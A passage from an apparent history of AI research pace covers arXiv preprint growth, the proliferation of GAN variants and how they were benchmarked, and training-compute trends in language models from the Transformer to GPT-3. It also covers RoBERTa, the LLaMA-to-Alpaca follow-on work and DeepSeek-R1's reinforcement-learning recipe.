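The doubling time depends on the period measured, even within one dataset. Tang and colleagues report a 148-fold rise over 25 years, which means a doubling about every 3.5 years. They also write that AI preprints increased tenfold roughly every six years, which means a doubling about every 1.8 years. At that rate, the rise over 25 years would be about 15,000-fold, so the rate can describe only the later, faster part of the period.

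The rising share of papers that authors post to arXiv probably distorts its counts more than anything else. At the conferences Sutton and Gong studied, that share rose at least 23-fold in ten years, enough to double the number of those conferences' papers on arXiv every 2.2 years even if they accepted the same number of papers each year. But 65% of ICML's 2017 papers were already on arXiv, so the share there could rise by only about half again. The machine-learning category, cs.LG, grew tenfold between 2015 and 2020, and the remaining possible increase in the share at conferences like ICML can't account for much of that. Much of the growth must have come from additional papers, or from authors who published elsewhere and had not used arXiv before.

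Adding up arXiv categories without removing duplicates counts cross-listed papers more than once. This inflates the total but doesn't necessarily change the doubling time. If authors listed every paper in two categories, the total would be twice as high each year and would grow at the same rate. Growth looks faster only if authors cross-list more often than they used to.

Philippe Fournier-Viger's *Too many machine learning papers?* reproduces a chart by Jeff Dean, David Patterson and Cliff Young, and gives a 2018 figure of about 100 machine-learning papers a day on arXiv, or some 33,000 a year. Tang and colleagues counted 33,396 papers across eight AI categories in all of 2019. Machine learning alone is unlikely to have reached that level a year earlier, so the chart probably covers more categories or includes duplicates.

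The definition of an AI paper can also change the measured growth rate. arXiv accepts applications of machine learning in cs.LG, so the category grows when scientists in other fields start to use neural networks, even if no more people study them. Stanford HAI counted AI papers in OpenAlex using software that searches titles and abstracts for thousands of computer-science topics. Its total for 2013 is nearly 19 times the number of AI papers on arXiv in 2015, so arXiv then held only about a twentieth of the AI literature by this broader definition. A server that starts with such a small share can grow very quickly as authors move to it.

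The 2024 OpenAlex count includes about 124,000 journal publications, about 62,500 in preprint repositories and about 62,000 at conferences. The text of the 2026 edition gives journals a 62.8% share, but by these counts it is just under half. Stanford HAI's 2021 edition, using Microsoft's broad database of publications, found only 9% more AI conference papers in 2019 than in 2010. A researcher who read arXiv's daily mailings in those years would have seen the two-year doubling, but the slower estimates are a better guide to how much AI research people were producing.

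## Generative adversarial networks, 2014 to 2018

Some AI topics grew much faster than the arXiv totals. One of the best-documented examples is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique for producing new images that resemble a collection of real ones. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues introduced it in a June 2014 preprint. By 2016 researchers were posting a new named version about once a week.

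### How a GAN works

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator mistakes more of its images for real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, expressed this as a contest over a single number, V:

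min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

G is the generator and D the discriminator. x is a real image, z is a list of random numbers, and G(z) is the image the generator makes from z. D(x) and D(G(z)) are the probabilities the discriminator gives that the real image and the generated image are real. E_x and E_z are averages over real images and over random inputs. Training the discriminator pushes V up (max), and training the generator pushes V down (min).

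If the discriminator gives every real image a probability of 0.9 and every fake 0.1, V is about −0.21, using natural logarithms. If it can't tell them apart and gives every image 0.5, V falls to −1.39. Goodfellow and his colleagues proved that the two networks reach equilibrium only when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones. The proof that training reaches this point assumes unlimited capacity. According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), it applies when each network's function can be changed directly, but real training can only adjust the network's weights.

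The formula also works poorly early in training, when the fakes are so bad that the discriminator gives them almost no chance of being real. The second term then hardly changes when the generator improves. The usual remedy is to train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. When the discriminator gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, this "non-saturating" version provides a training signal 99 times as strong as the original.

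### Why it was easy to vary

Researchers could create and name a new method by changing one part of this design. The survey *Adversarial Training in Affective Computing and Sentiment Analysis* (2018) sorted the variants into four groups, by whether they changed the optimisation, the structure, the type of network or the task.

The loss, the formula that training minimises, was an obvious thing to change. Least-squares GAN replaced its logarithms with squared errors. Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), from January 2017, changed what the loss measures. Suppose all the real data are at 0 on a line and all the generated data are at another point, θ. The original loss corresponds to a measure of difference that has the same value wherever θ is, so it gives no indication of which way to move the generated data. In this example, WGAN uses the distance |θ|, which shrinks as the generated data approach the real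 data.

Other researchers changed the networks or their inputs. DCGAN used convolutional networks for both the generator and the discriminator, and C-RNN-GAN used recurrent networks to generate music. Conditional GANs give both networks extra information, such as the label "cat", so that a user can choose what to generate. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) used a written description instead of a label.

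Researchers also applied the method, largely unchanged, to new data. Between 2016 and early 2018 they published GANs for health records, passwords, malware, underwater photographs, particle showers and the plant Arabidopsis.

### Counting the GAN Zoo

In April 2017 Avinash Hindupur, who wrote a weekly AI newsletter, began a public list of every named GAN. Hindupur's *The GAN Zoo* (2017) begins with the remark "every week, new GAN papers are coming out", and anyone can propose an addition. Germain's lecture slides, *Modèles génératifs* (2018), reproduce the list as it stood in late February 2018, with 297 names. Most entries link to arXiv, so the names can be counted by date using the papers' identifiers.

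| Period | Named GANs | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2 | 5 months |
| 2015 | 4 | 3 months |
| 2016 | 48 | 7.6 days |
| 2017 | 214 | 1.7 days |
| January to late February 2018 | 26 | 2.1 days |

(The gap for 2014 is the time between the original GAN and the first conditional one. Three more entries have links that don't show a date.)

The rate of new GANs rose from one every five months to one a week in about two years. From 2015 to 2017 the annual number doubled about every four months, while the total number of AI preprints took nearly two years to double. GANs started from almost nothing and drew researchers from other topics, so their growth does not show how fast AI research as a whole grew.

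The weekly average for 2016 also doesn't show how uneven the pace was. The list has ten GANs from the first half of that year and fifteen from November alone.

The apparent slowdown in 2018 probably reflects the time contributors took to add papers to the list. QbitAI (量子位), a Chinese technology outlet, reproduced the list soon after it began, when it had 74 names. That copy contains 37 of the 48 GANs from 2016, so nearly a quarter of them were still missing months after the year ended. A later copy of *The GAN Zoo* on GitHub has 501 names and, judging by its newest entries, dates from about September 2018. If all the names added since February were new papers, the average gap in 2018 was about 1.2 days. Some were older, so the true gap was somewhat longer.

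### What the list includes and leaves out

The list contains more names than distinct ideas. In the February copy, two papers each appear under two names. In March and April 2017, three teams posted DiscoGAN, CycleGAN and DualGAN, which all learn to convert one kind of image into another, such as horses into zebras, without matched pairs of examples. All three check the result in much the same way, by converting the image back and comparing it with the original. Some different methods also have similar names. Four are called SGAN, and three others are called SEGAN, SeGAN and SegAN. The later copy also includes a chip design for running GANs and a method for detecting their output.

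But the list leaves out every GAN paper without a catchy name. *All about the GANs* (Kim, 2018) reposts a broader list that includes many of these, such as papers on detecting prostate cancer and on spotting abnormal events in video. Holger Caesar stopped adding papers to his own list, *really-awesome-gan*, in November 2017 because GANs had gone from "an exotic topic to the mainstream".

Using a much looser definition, *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) reports about 11,800 papers "related to GANs" in 2018, or 32 a day. That is more than a third of the number of AI preprints Tang and colleagues found for all of 2019, so the count probably includes many papers that only used or mentioned GANs. In computer vision, the number of GAN papers rose every year from 2014 to 2019, according to *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019).

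### Were the new versions better?

Most of these papers reported an improvement, but the researchers had usually tuned the new method themselves and chosen what to compare it with. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues at Google Brain set out to make a neutral comparison in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017). They tested seven versions: the original minimax GAN, its non-saturating form, WGAN, WGAN-GP (a revision of WGAN), least-squares GAN, DRAGAN and BEGAN. They used four image datasets of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and celebrity faces.

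Each version got the same tuning budget. For every collection, the researchers tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. They scored the results mainly by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network and compares the features it computes:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

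Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images, and Σ_r and Σ_g describe how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is 0 when the averages and variation are identical, so lower is better.

Most GAN versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, and none consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from 2014. Lucic and his colleagues concluded that reported improvements may come more from larger computing budgets and tuning than from better algorithms.

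Unequal tuning can make a new method look better than an old one when the two are equally good. Suppose both methods' scores follow the same bell curve across settings. If researchers try 100 settings for their new method and 5 for the old one, the new method's best score will be about 1.3 standard deviations higher on average.

The choice of loss could still help on a particular dataset. WGAN-GP did much better than the non-saturating GAN on celebrity faces, but worse on handwritten digits. The study also used the same network design for nearly all the versions, which was necessary for a fair test of the losses but meant that it couldn't show whether better networks would help.

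### The variants that lasted

Better networks did help, and the improvement was too large to put down to tuning. According to Wang (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, the best FID on ImageNet fell by nearly two thirds in 2018, from 27.62 to 18.65 with SAGAN and then to 9.6 with BigGAN. SAGAN let distant parts of an image influence each other. BigGAN mostly used larger networks and larger batches of images, which fits Lucic and his colleagues' point about computing budgets.

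Generated faces improved in a similar way. Progressive GAN, from October 2017, started training on tiny images and added layers for finer detail as training went on. In December 2018, Nvidia researchers built on it with StyleGAN, which controlled the image's style separately at each level of detail. Nvidia released new versions in 2020 and 2021.

In January 2019 Goodfellow linked to five papers to show four and a half years of progress in generating faces: the original GAN, DCGAN, CoGAN, Progressive GAN and StyleGAN. Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks* reproduces the list. These papers appeared on average more than 13 months apart, though new GAN names began to appear almost daily during the same period.

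The papers covered by MMGeneration, a software library of pretrained image generators, are a less personal selection. There are 17, according to its *Model Zoo Statistics*, and eleven of them introduced GANs between 2015 and 2018. Nine of those GANs are among the 501 names in the later copy of the GAN Zoo, making up fewer than one in fifty of the names.

Of the eleven GANs in the library, one dates from 2015, two from 2016, four from 2017 and four from 2018, with an average gap of a little under four months. From 2015 to 2017, the number of named GANs rose 54-fold, but the number in the library rose only fourfold. The library counts are small, but they suggest that the share of lasting papers fell steeply as the volume grew.

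One in fifty is probably too low an estimate of the share of named GAN papers that were useful to somebody. A GAN that simulates particle showers could matter to physicists but would never appear in a library of image generators. The library also includes WGAN-GP but not the original WGAN, which supplied the main idea. *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Chakraborty, Reddy K S and colleagues, 2023) lists WGAN as a notable variant, along with conditional GAN, CycleGAN and StyleGAN. But even if the true share were five times as high, nine out of ten named GANs would have had little lasting influence.

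### After diffusion models

In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI published "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis". A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps. Diffusion models soon replaced GANs as the standard way to generate images, and work on making GAN training more stable became much less important.

GANs kept one advantage, speed, because a generator makes an image in a single pass, while a diffusion model may need dozens. Several teams therefore combined the two, using a discriminator to train diffusion models that need only a few steps. The *'GAN' directory* on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen lists two examples from 2023, "Adversarial Diffusion Distillation" and UFOGen. The site's *'StyleGAN' directory* includes the 2024 paper "The GAN Is Dead; Long Live the GAN!"

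### Could anyone have known at the time?

Researchers in 2017 had few ways to tell which GANs were important. They had no equivalent of the ImageNet contest, and FID was introduced only that year. *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks*, an essay in the online journal Distill, notes that researchers still relied partly on "folklore" about which image collections were easiest to model.

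Early popularity did not reliably indicate a version's performance or later use. The list Kim reposted shows 82 citations for BEGAN, which was about a year old, and 86 for AC-GAN, which was five months older. BEGAN did not consistently beat the original GAN, and MMGeneration includes neither BEGAN nor AC-GAN. Citations also did not always match interest in the code. Bayesian GAN had 3 citations but 804 GitHub stars, which users give to projects as bookmarks.

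A large comparison on equal terms was a better guide, but it took a lot of computing power and came late. Lucic and his colleagues posted theirs in November 2017, when the GAN Zoo already listed well over 200 names. Even people who followed the topic closely missed papers. In late February 2018, the GAN Zoo still didn't include Progressive GAN, four months after its preprint appeared.

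## Language models and the competition for computing power, 2017 to 2026

In June 2017, when a new GAN was appearing every couple of days, researchers at Google published a network design for machine translation called the Transformer. It became the basis of large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate it. Within three years, eight well-known language models based on the Transformer had followed. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each one.

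| Date | Model | Published by | Training compute | Months since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | Google | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 12 |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 4 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4 |
| June 2019 | XLNet | Carnegie Mellon University, Google | 6.2 × 10²¹ | 4 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook, University of Washington | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 1 |
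| September 2019 | ALBERT | Google, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2 |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 3.3 × 10²² | 1 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ | 7 |

These landmarks came 4.4 months apart on average, compared with 5.2 years for the neural-network landmarks of 1986 to 2012. From the first to the last, training compute grew about 42,000-fold. (Epoch AI dates ALBERT to February 2020, probably from a revision, since the preprint first appeared in September 2019. The choice doesn't affect the average, which depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of models.)

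This list also reflects hindsight. Epoch AI's data include about 60 notable language models from the same three years, or one every 18 days. Histories of language models now rarely mention the fifteen that refined LSTM, the design from 1997.

### A design that rivals could reuse

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Transformer's main operation, attention, lets each token draw on information from the others. For token i, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query with every token's key and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values:

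outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of each key, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1. If "it" refers to a dog mentioned earlier in a sentence, a well-trained network can give "dog" a large weight when processing "it". An LSTM has to read a text one token at a time, but a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, so a team with more GPUs can train it faster.

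Later teams mostly kept this design and changed the size of the network or what it learned to predict. GPT predicted each token from the ones before it, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 were mainly larger versions. BERT filled in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. XLNet predicted tokens in many different orders, and T5 treated every task as turning one text into another. ALBERT saved memory by using the same weights in every layer.

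The trained networks could also be reused. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues first trained a network on unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining. They then adapted it to each task, such as answering questions, by adding a single output layer and training the whole network further on examples of that task. They set records on eleven language tasks without redesigning the network for each one.

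### GLUE and its human baseline

Teams compared many of these models on GLUE, a benchmark released in April 2018. It combines nine datasets that test language understanding. In some of the tasks, for instance, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. As with ImageNet, the organisers keep the test answers private, and a public leaderboard ranks teams by their average score.

BERT scored 80.5 on the GLUE benchmark in October 2018, 7.7 points above the previous best. By July 25, 2019, the leaderboard showed 87.6 for MT-DNN, 88.4 for XLNet and 88.5 for RoBERTa, as Liu, Ott and colleagues reported in *RoBERTa* (2019). Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman had estimated that people with little training score 87.1, so models passed the human baseline within about 15 months of GLUE's release. SuperGLUE, a harder successor, had already come out in May 2019.

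The leaderboard scores somewhat overstate the progress. One GLUE task gives a question and a sentence and asks whether the sentence contains the answer. The top entries in 2019 compared several candidate sentences and picked the best. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task much simpler. RoBERTa scored 98.9% this way on the test questions, but 94.7% on a separate set of questions when it judged each sentence alone. If the easier method caused the whole difference, it would have added almost half a point to RoBERTa's GLUE average. RoBERTa's leaderboard entry also combined five to seven models for each task.

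### How RoBERTa overtook XLNet

Liu and colleagues set out to replicate BERT and concluded that Google had trained it far too little. Their model, RoBERTa, is BERT with better settings, more text and more training. Facebook AI (2019) said Google's open release of BERT had made the study possible.

BERT's pretraining picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, replaces most of them with a blank, and trains the network to recover the originals. The loss is

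loss = −(1/|M|) × Σ_{i∈M} log p(xᵢ)

where M is the set of picked tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability the network gives to the correct token xᵢ. BERT also learned to judge whether two passages had been next to each other in the original text.

Liu and colleagues dropped this second task. They also hid different tokens each time they reused a text, and used much larger batches (the groups of texts a network processes between adjustments to its weights). Then they added data and training time in stages. The table shows accuracy after each stage on MNLI, the GLUE task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

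| Model | Training text | Sequences processed | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 GB | 0.26 billion | 86.6% |
| RoBERTa, BERT's text | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.0% |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 160 GB | 2.4 billion | 90.0% |
| RoBERTa, longest training | 160 GB | 4 billion | 90.2% |

Two thirds of the improvement over BERT came before the team added more text. But that first stage also processed about three times as many sequences as BERT's training had, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from better settings and how much from more computing. In a fairer comparison, using smaller models trained on BERT's original number of batches, dropping the second task and reformatting the input raised MNLI accuracy only from 84.0% to 84.7%.

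XLNet was still ahead at that budget, with 85.6% to 85.8%, so its method may have been better for a given amount of computing. RoBERTa reached the top of the leaderboard with about 37% more training compute than XLNet. Liu and colleagues noted that rival methods might also improve with more tuning, the same difficulty Lucic and colleagues had found when comparing GANs.

The run that used 0.8 billion sequences from BERT's training text took about a day on 1,024 GPUs, so the longest run probably took about five days. In 2012, AlexNet took about as long to train on two GPUs.

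RoBERTa came out five weeks after XLNet, but nine and a half months after BERT, the model it built on. As with the ImageNet records of early 2015, the five-week gap only separates competing results. Competitors still watched each other closely. Liu and colleagues used XLNet's scores as the ones for RoBERTa to beat, and a revised version of *XLNet* (2019) cites RoBERTa and ALBERT, both released after the original version.

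### A doubling every five or six months

Developers don't always report training compute. Outsiders can estimate it by counting the operations that a network's design requires, or from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

RoBERTa's 1,024 GPUs could each perform at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 5.5 × 10²² in total over five days. Epoch AI's estimate of 8.5 × 10²¹ operations implies that they averaged about 15% of their peak speed.

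Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) estimated the training compute of more than 120 important systems dating back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with improvements in computer chips, and about every six months after that. In 2018, OpenAI researchers had estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months, but from only about 15 systems. The 2022 analysis also identified a group of very large models, mostly from big companies, that began appearing around 2015. They used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other models from the same year, but their compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

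That slower trend didn't last, at least for language models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, the compute used for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. At fivefold a year, compute would increase more than 20-fold in about 23 months, the time it took the number of AI preprints to double in the late 2010s.

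### Faster for some labs, out of reach for others

More computing power can help a lab release models sooner. A team with more GPUs can test more designs at once and finish a training run of the same size sooner. Epoch AI reports that revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world's total has grown.

Labs have used part of their extra compute to train bigger models for longer. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown about 40% a year since 2020. At that rate, a run that took one month in 2020 would take more than five months in 2025. Training times may stop growing at about nine months, which leading models could reach around 2027. A lab planning a longer run would probably do better to start later, with improved chips and methods.

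The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and few universities could pay for it even at the start. A research group with one of the eight-GPU machines used to train RoBERTa would have needed about 21 months to repeat the model's longest run. GPT-3, which took 36 times as much computing power to train, came out ten months after RoBERTa. Universities contributed to three of the landmark papers from 2017 to 2020, each time with Google or Facebook.

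Researchers without that much computing power could still study the results. Google had released BERT's weights, so anyone with a modest computer could examine what the network had learned. This work became a field known as BERTology. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey by Anna Rogers, Olga Kovaleva and Anna Rumshisky, covers more than 150 studies of the model that appeared within about two years of its release, or more than one a week. An expensive model can therefore lead to many papers and shorten the follow-on lag, even as fewer groups can afford to build the next one.

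Universities produced 85% of AI publications in 2023 and companies 7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Companies now build most of the notable models, though universities led until 2014. Of the 102 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 93 on their own and universities produced two.

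### Have the landmarks kept accelerating?

Stanford HAI takes its yearly counts from Epoch AI's database of notable models. The table compares the counts from March 2025 with those from April 2026.

| Year of release | Counted by March 2025 | Counted by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32 | 33 |
| 2015 | 28 | 29 |
| 2016 | 50 | 49 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
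| 2021 | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 102 |

By the later count, a notable model came out every 11 days in 2014 and every three days in 2023. The pace has been slightly slower since. From 2014 to 2025, the number of notable models released each year doubled about every seven years. AI preprints grew much faster, while AI publications in general grew at a similar rate, doubling every 8.2 years.

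The latest figures in each edition are unreliable, because Epoch AI keeps finding models it had missed. In March 2025, the number of notable models appeared to have dropped by 42% in a year. Stanford HAI suggested several reasons, including larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches, but warned that Epoch AI might have missed some releases. Counting the models added since, the drop is 18%.

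The first version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) chapter used data from February 12 and counted 95 notable models from 2025, 50 of them American. It reported a decline from 98 models in 2024. By April 22 the count for 2025 had reached 102, including 59 American models. This turned the decline into a small rise, although the revised chapter still describes a decline. If the February count grew by the same proportion as the first count for 2024 did, the total for 2025 would be about 150.

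Many of the late additions are probably minor models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, staff aim to add the most prominent releases within days, while others can take months. A model can qualify as notable through heavy citation, a high training cost, a record score on a recognised benchmark, a million monthly users or historical significance. Staff can also add models at their discretion.

The cost criterion gets stricter as the leading labs spend more, because the minimum is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. The citation threshold has also risen from the 1,000 in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, which might explain why the count for 2018 fell from 51 to 37. With a fixed standard, the recent figures would probably be higher relative to the older ones.

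Notable models came out increasingly often until about 2023, but these counts don't show that the acceleration continued after that. The leading companies may still have sped up. OpenAI released 20 notable models in 2025, or about one every 18 days, compared with seven in the first count for 2024. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 44% of the 2025 total.

The intervals between flagship GPT models lengthened while the number of models from all developers grew. GPT-2 came eight months after GPT, GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. These intervals are only a rough measure, because companies choose their own version numbers.

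The intervals between named model versions don't shorten steadily. In Epoch AI's compute data, GPT-4 Turbo came 236 days after GPT-4, GPT-4o came 189 days after that, and GPT-4.5 came 290 days later, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came 237 days after Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 108 days after that, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 249 days later. The data leave out models without a compute estimate, so a complete list would have shorter gaps. For example, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which are missing from the data, came out in September 2024, between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

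### From papers to system cards

Epoch AI's compute data run to September 2025 but contain no Gemini model later than Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. Gaps like this have become common as companies publish less about how they train their models.

The RoBERTa paper listed the sources and size of its training text, the batch size, the number of training steps and the hardware, so a rival with enough GPUs could repeat the work. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave benchmark scores but withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The report included a system card, which describes a model's risks, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI and Anthropic now usually publish a system card with a major model instead of a full research paper.

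A system card can cover matters the RoBERTa paper never raised, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it usually omits the details needed to reproduce the model's training. Rivals still have public benchmarks and know roughly how a Transformer works, but they can't retrain GPT-4 with better settings the way Facebook retrained BERT. They have to work out the missing steps themselves, hire people who know them, or build on models whose developers disclose more.

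Developers also release training code less often. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 81 of the 102 notable models and made it open source for four, according to Stanford HAI. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications from 2022 but only seven of those from 2023, a drop Stanford HAI connects to company labs publishing less often or in less detail. The 2023 figure is provisional because those papers had had little time to be cited.

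Secrecy also makes the trend in training compute harder to measure. When Epoch AI can't count operations or work from the hardware, it may estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Such an estimate can't be used as evidence that more compute leads to better scores. Epoch AI labels its least certain figures as accurate only to within a factor of 30 in either direction, which is about two years of growth in training compute for leading language models.

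## LLaMA in 2023 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

Outside researchers can build on a finished model if they can download it, even when its training run was secret and they can't repeat it. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 for anyone to use. The first well-known follow-on work appeared 17 days after LLaMA and four days after R1.

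### From LLaMA to Alpaca

According to *LLaMA* (2023), the version with 13 billion weights outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of its size, and Meta hoped that releasing the models would speed up research. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case. A week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, making the weights available to anyone, CyberScoop reported. Meta said it would keep sharing its research despite the leak, according to Fortune (2023).

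| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since release | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Meta releases LLaMA to approved researchers | 0 | – |
| March 3 | The weights leak | 7 | – |
| March 13 | Stanford researchers release Alpaca | 17 | Under $600 |
| March 30 | A team from several universities releases Vicuna | 34 | About $300 |
| April 3 | Berkeley researchers release Koala | 38 | Under $100 |

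Alpaca probably didn't depend on the leak, since university researchers could apply to Meta for access. But the leak let hobbyists join in. By March 14 LLaMA was running on an old Pixel 5 phone at about one token a second, according to programmer Simon Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

RoBERTa took nine and a half months to follow BERT, even though Google released BERT's weights too. Alpaca came faster mostly because its developers only adjusted a model that Meta had already trained, while RoBERTa's developers trained a new one from scratch.

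### Fine-tuning on another model's answers

LLaMA was trained to continue text, so it often failed to follow instructions. Developers can fix this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Paying people to write good examples is expensive, so in *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had another language model write them.

They started with 175 human-written instructions and answers from an earlier project, Self-Instruct. Using some of these as prompts, they generated 52,000 examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for under $500. Training the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost under $100.

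The $600 paid only for the last step. Meta had already used about 82,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the same model, more than 3,400 times the 24 GPU-hours Alpaca needed.

Five of Alpaca's developers then compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, a sample so small that its true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The test instructions, like the seed examples, came from the Self-Instruct project, so they favoured a model trained on that kind of request.

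Vicuna's developers avoided the cost of generating examples by using ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. They reported that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

### Low-rank adaptation

Alpaca's developers adjusted all 7 billion weights. Within days, a programmer repeated the training on a single gaming GPU in a few hours, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique Microsoft researchers had published in 2021.

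LoRA leaves each large matrix of weights, W, as it is and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, so there are 256 times fewer weights to train.

LoRA mainly saves memory. For every weight it trains, a computer normally stores several extra numbers, such as the size and direction of the weight's recent changes. With LoRA, it stores these only for A and B. It still has to hold W in memory and use it in every calculation, so training doesn't become 256 times faster. LoRA also works well only if the correction is simple enough for two small matrices to express, which seems to be true of learning to follow instructions.

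LoRA was almost two years old when LLaMA came out. Until then, researchers outside the big companies had the method but no strong model to use it on.

### Style without knowledge

In May 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues) tested whether models like Alpaca and Vicuna had really caught up with ChatGPT. The team included all seven developers of Koala, so it was also checking its own earlier work.

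The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Tests with known answers gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the LLaMA model with 13 billion weights scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Fine-tuning on more conversations didn't help with facts or coding, but it did make the model sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge probably mistook confidence for accuracy.

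Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the same LLaMA scored 27, closing almost two thirds of the gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. However, they tested only simple ways of collecting that data, and their largest base model had 13 billion weights.

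### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure, which needs no examples of human reasoning:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem with a known answer.
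2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. There is a separate reward for using the required format.
3. The training software compares each reward, rᵢ, with the others in the group to get a score, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. It adjusts the weights so that solutions with positive scores become more likely and the rest less likely.

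If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added further training stages to make R1. DeepSeek also released six smaller open models that it had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples generated with R1, the approach used for Alpaca.

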